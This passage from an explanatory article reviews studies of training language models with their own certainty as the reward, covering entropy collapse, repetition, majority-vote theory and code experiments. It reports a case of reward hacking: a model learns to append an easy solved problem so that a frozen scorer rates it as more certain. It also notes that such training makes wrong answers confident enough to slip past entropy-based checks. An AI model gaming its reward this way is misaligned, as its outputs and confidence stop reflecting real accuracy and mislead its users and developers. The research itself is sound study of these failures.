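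Gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 23.6% to 24.3%, and a model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

### Repeating one character

Repetition is the extreme form of the padding that lowers mean entropy, since each copy of a phrase makes the next one easier to predict. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model that already repeated itself fairly often, on maths problems with negative token entropy as the reward. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt, producing output with almost no entropy and no content.

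Intuitor, the method proposed in the same paper, rewards self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues used to rank answers. On the same small model, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.2% to 71.1%, mostly because the model began writing coherent answers. On the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the entropy and self-certainty rewards led to similar peaks in accuracy, but accuracy then declined steadily under the entropy reward while responses grew longer. With Intuitor, accuracy stayed near its peak throughout the comparison, which covered two passes through the data.

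Training on self-certainty failed when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score the responses. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised the average certainty. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model scored the responses.

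Using a frozen scorer differs from using the fixed preferences of Tian and colleagues. They fixed the texts as well as the scores, so a model couldn't be rewarded for producing a new kind of text during training.

### Why these rewards sharpen what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why continuous rewards of this kind help at first and then fail. They start from the standard objective in reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best possible model for that objective is

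$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. When the reward comes from the model's own certainty, the training multiplies up what the model already favours.

Their main proof uses majority voting, where a response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If that answer has probability $p$, its odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ each time the model reaches the optimum. Consider again a model that gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, and suppose it gives one other wrong answer in the remaining 30%. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities change like this:

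| Round | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 1% | 1% |

The entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.14 nats while the right answer almost disappears. If the most common answer had been right, the same process would have raised accuracy from 40% to 97%. Real training is slower because it takes only one small step per round. The proof also assumes that the most common answer stays the same and that each update makes it more likely. He and colleagues checked these assumptions in experiments. A more general argument in the paper extends the result to rewards based on entropy and other measures of certainty.

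On any one question, training a model to prefer its own low-entropy outputs can at best teach it to give the answer that would win a majority vote among its samples. If the model doesn't know someone's birthday, this training could make things worse. Settling on one of the 365 dates lowers the entropy from 5.9 nats towards zero, but the chance of being right is still 1 in 365, and a detector that relies on entropy would no longer flag the answer. Training on fixed preferences between long texts can avoid this, because the model can learn to leave the birthday out.

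### The rise and fall

To test the theory, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding the model for agreeing with its own majority answer worked as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and strength of the penalty for five rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

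The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Negative mean token entropy | Repetition |
| Mean log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

The short answers and the repetition follow from the length biases described earlier. Rewarding the probability of a whole response favours short answers, while rewarding the average over its tokens favours padding. Majority voting uses only the final answer, so padding does not increase the reward.

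The team also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

The team chose six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Training on any of them reinforced the error, but surprisingly, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. These gains can't have come from learning correct solutions to the training problems. One explanation, which the paper takes from earlier work, is that early gains come from learning the right output format.

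Some models took much longer to collapse than others. With majority voting as the reward, the Llama-3.1-8B base model collapsed by step 40 and the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model by step 200. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. The time to collapse could therefore help developers choose a model for such training, even if they use the reward for nothing else.

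### Are small datasets safe?

He and colleagues found one setting that avoided collapse, majority voting on 32 or 128 problems. The model stayed stable for all 600 steps, while training on 512 or more problems led to collapse. The smaller sets also changed the model less. With 32 problems, its divergence from the original reached 0.057, about half the figure for 512.

The team then chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two separate maths tests still improved. "Safe" here means that the training didn't harm the model's answers to other problems. If the same happened with factual questions, anyone who asked one of the 32 would still get a confident wrong answer.

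These tests used majority voting, which was among the slowest rewards to fail, so they don't show that an entropy reward is equally safe on small datasets. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 279 programming problems with four rewards based on certainty, including token entropy. The small dataset delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Accuracy on the training problems fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty, but was about 14% with token entropy. This dataset's size falls between the 128 problems that were safe for maths and the 512 that weren't, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

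### More confidence in right and wrong programs

Jin and colleagues also trained the model on 6,753 programming problems and compared the four certainty rewards with a reward for passing tests. Accuracy with the token entropy reward peaked at 16.6% at step 30. With the test reward, accuracy reached 15.4% at step 100 and was still improving, while all four certainty rewards had levelled off or declined.

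By then, those four rewards had cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 for training with real tests. In maths, entropy rewards had instead produced long, repetitive outputs. The model in this study started with very long chains of reasoning, and words associated with reasoning became much rarer during training. Its responses probably got shorter because it lowered its entropy by cutting passages where it explored different approaches.

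The most important result for truthfulness is that training on self-certainty made the model more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, so the scores of the two groups overlapped more than they did after training on real tests. The other three rewards had the same effect. The trained model's errors would therefore be harder to detect from these scores, even with a new threshold.

Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in maths, where Intuitor separated right from wrong answers better than training on correct answers did. Their standard run for models of this size lasted 58 steps, while Jin and colleagues measured confidence at step 105, so the stage of training may explain part of the disagreement.

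Stopping early also affects how well the model can recover. When Jin and colleagues switched the reward from self-certainty to real tests after 50 steps, the model reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as using real tests from the start (15.4%). When they switched after 105 steps, it reached only 12.0%. By then its outputs varied so little that the real tests had few differences to reward.
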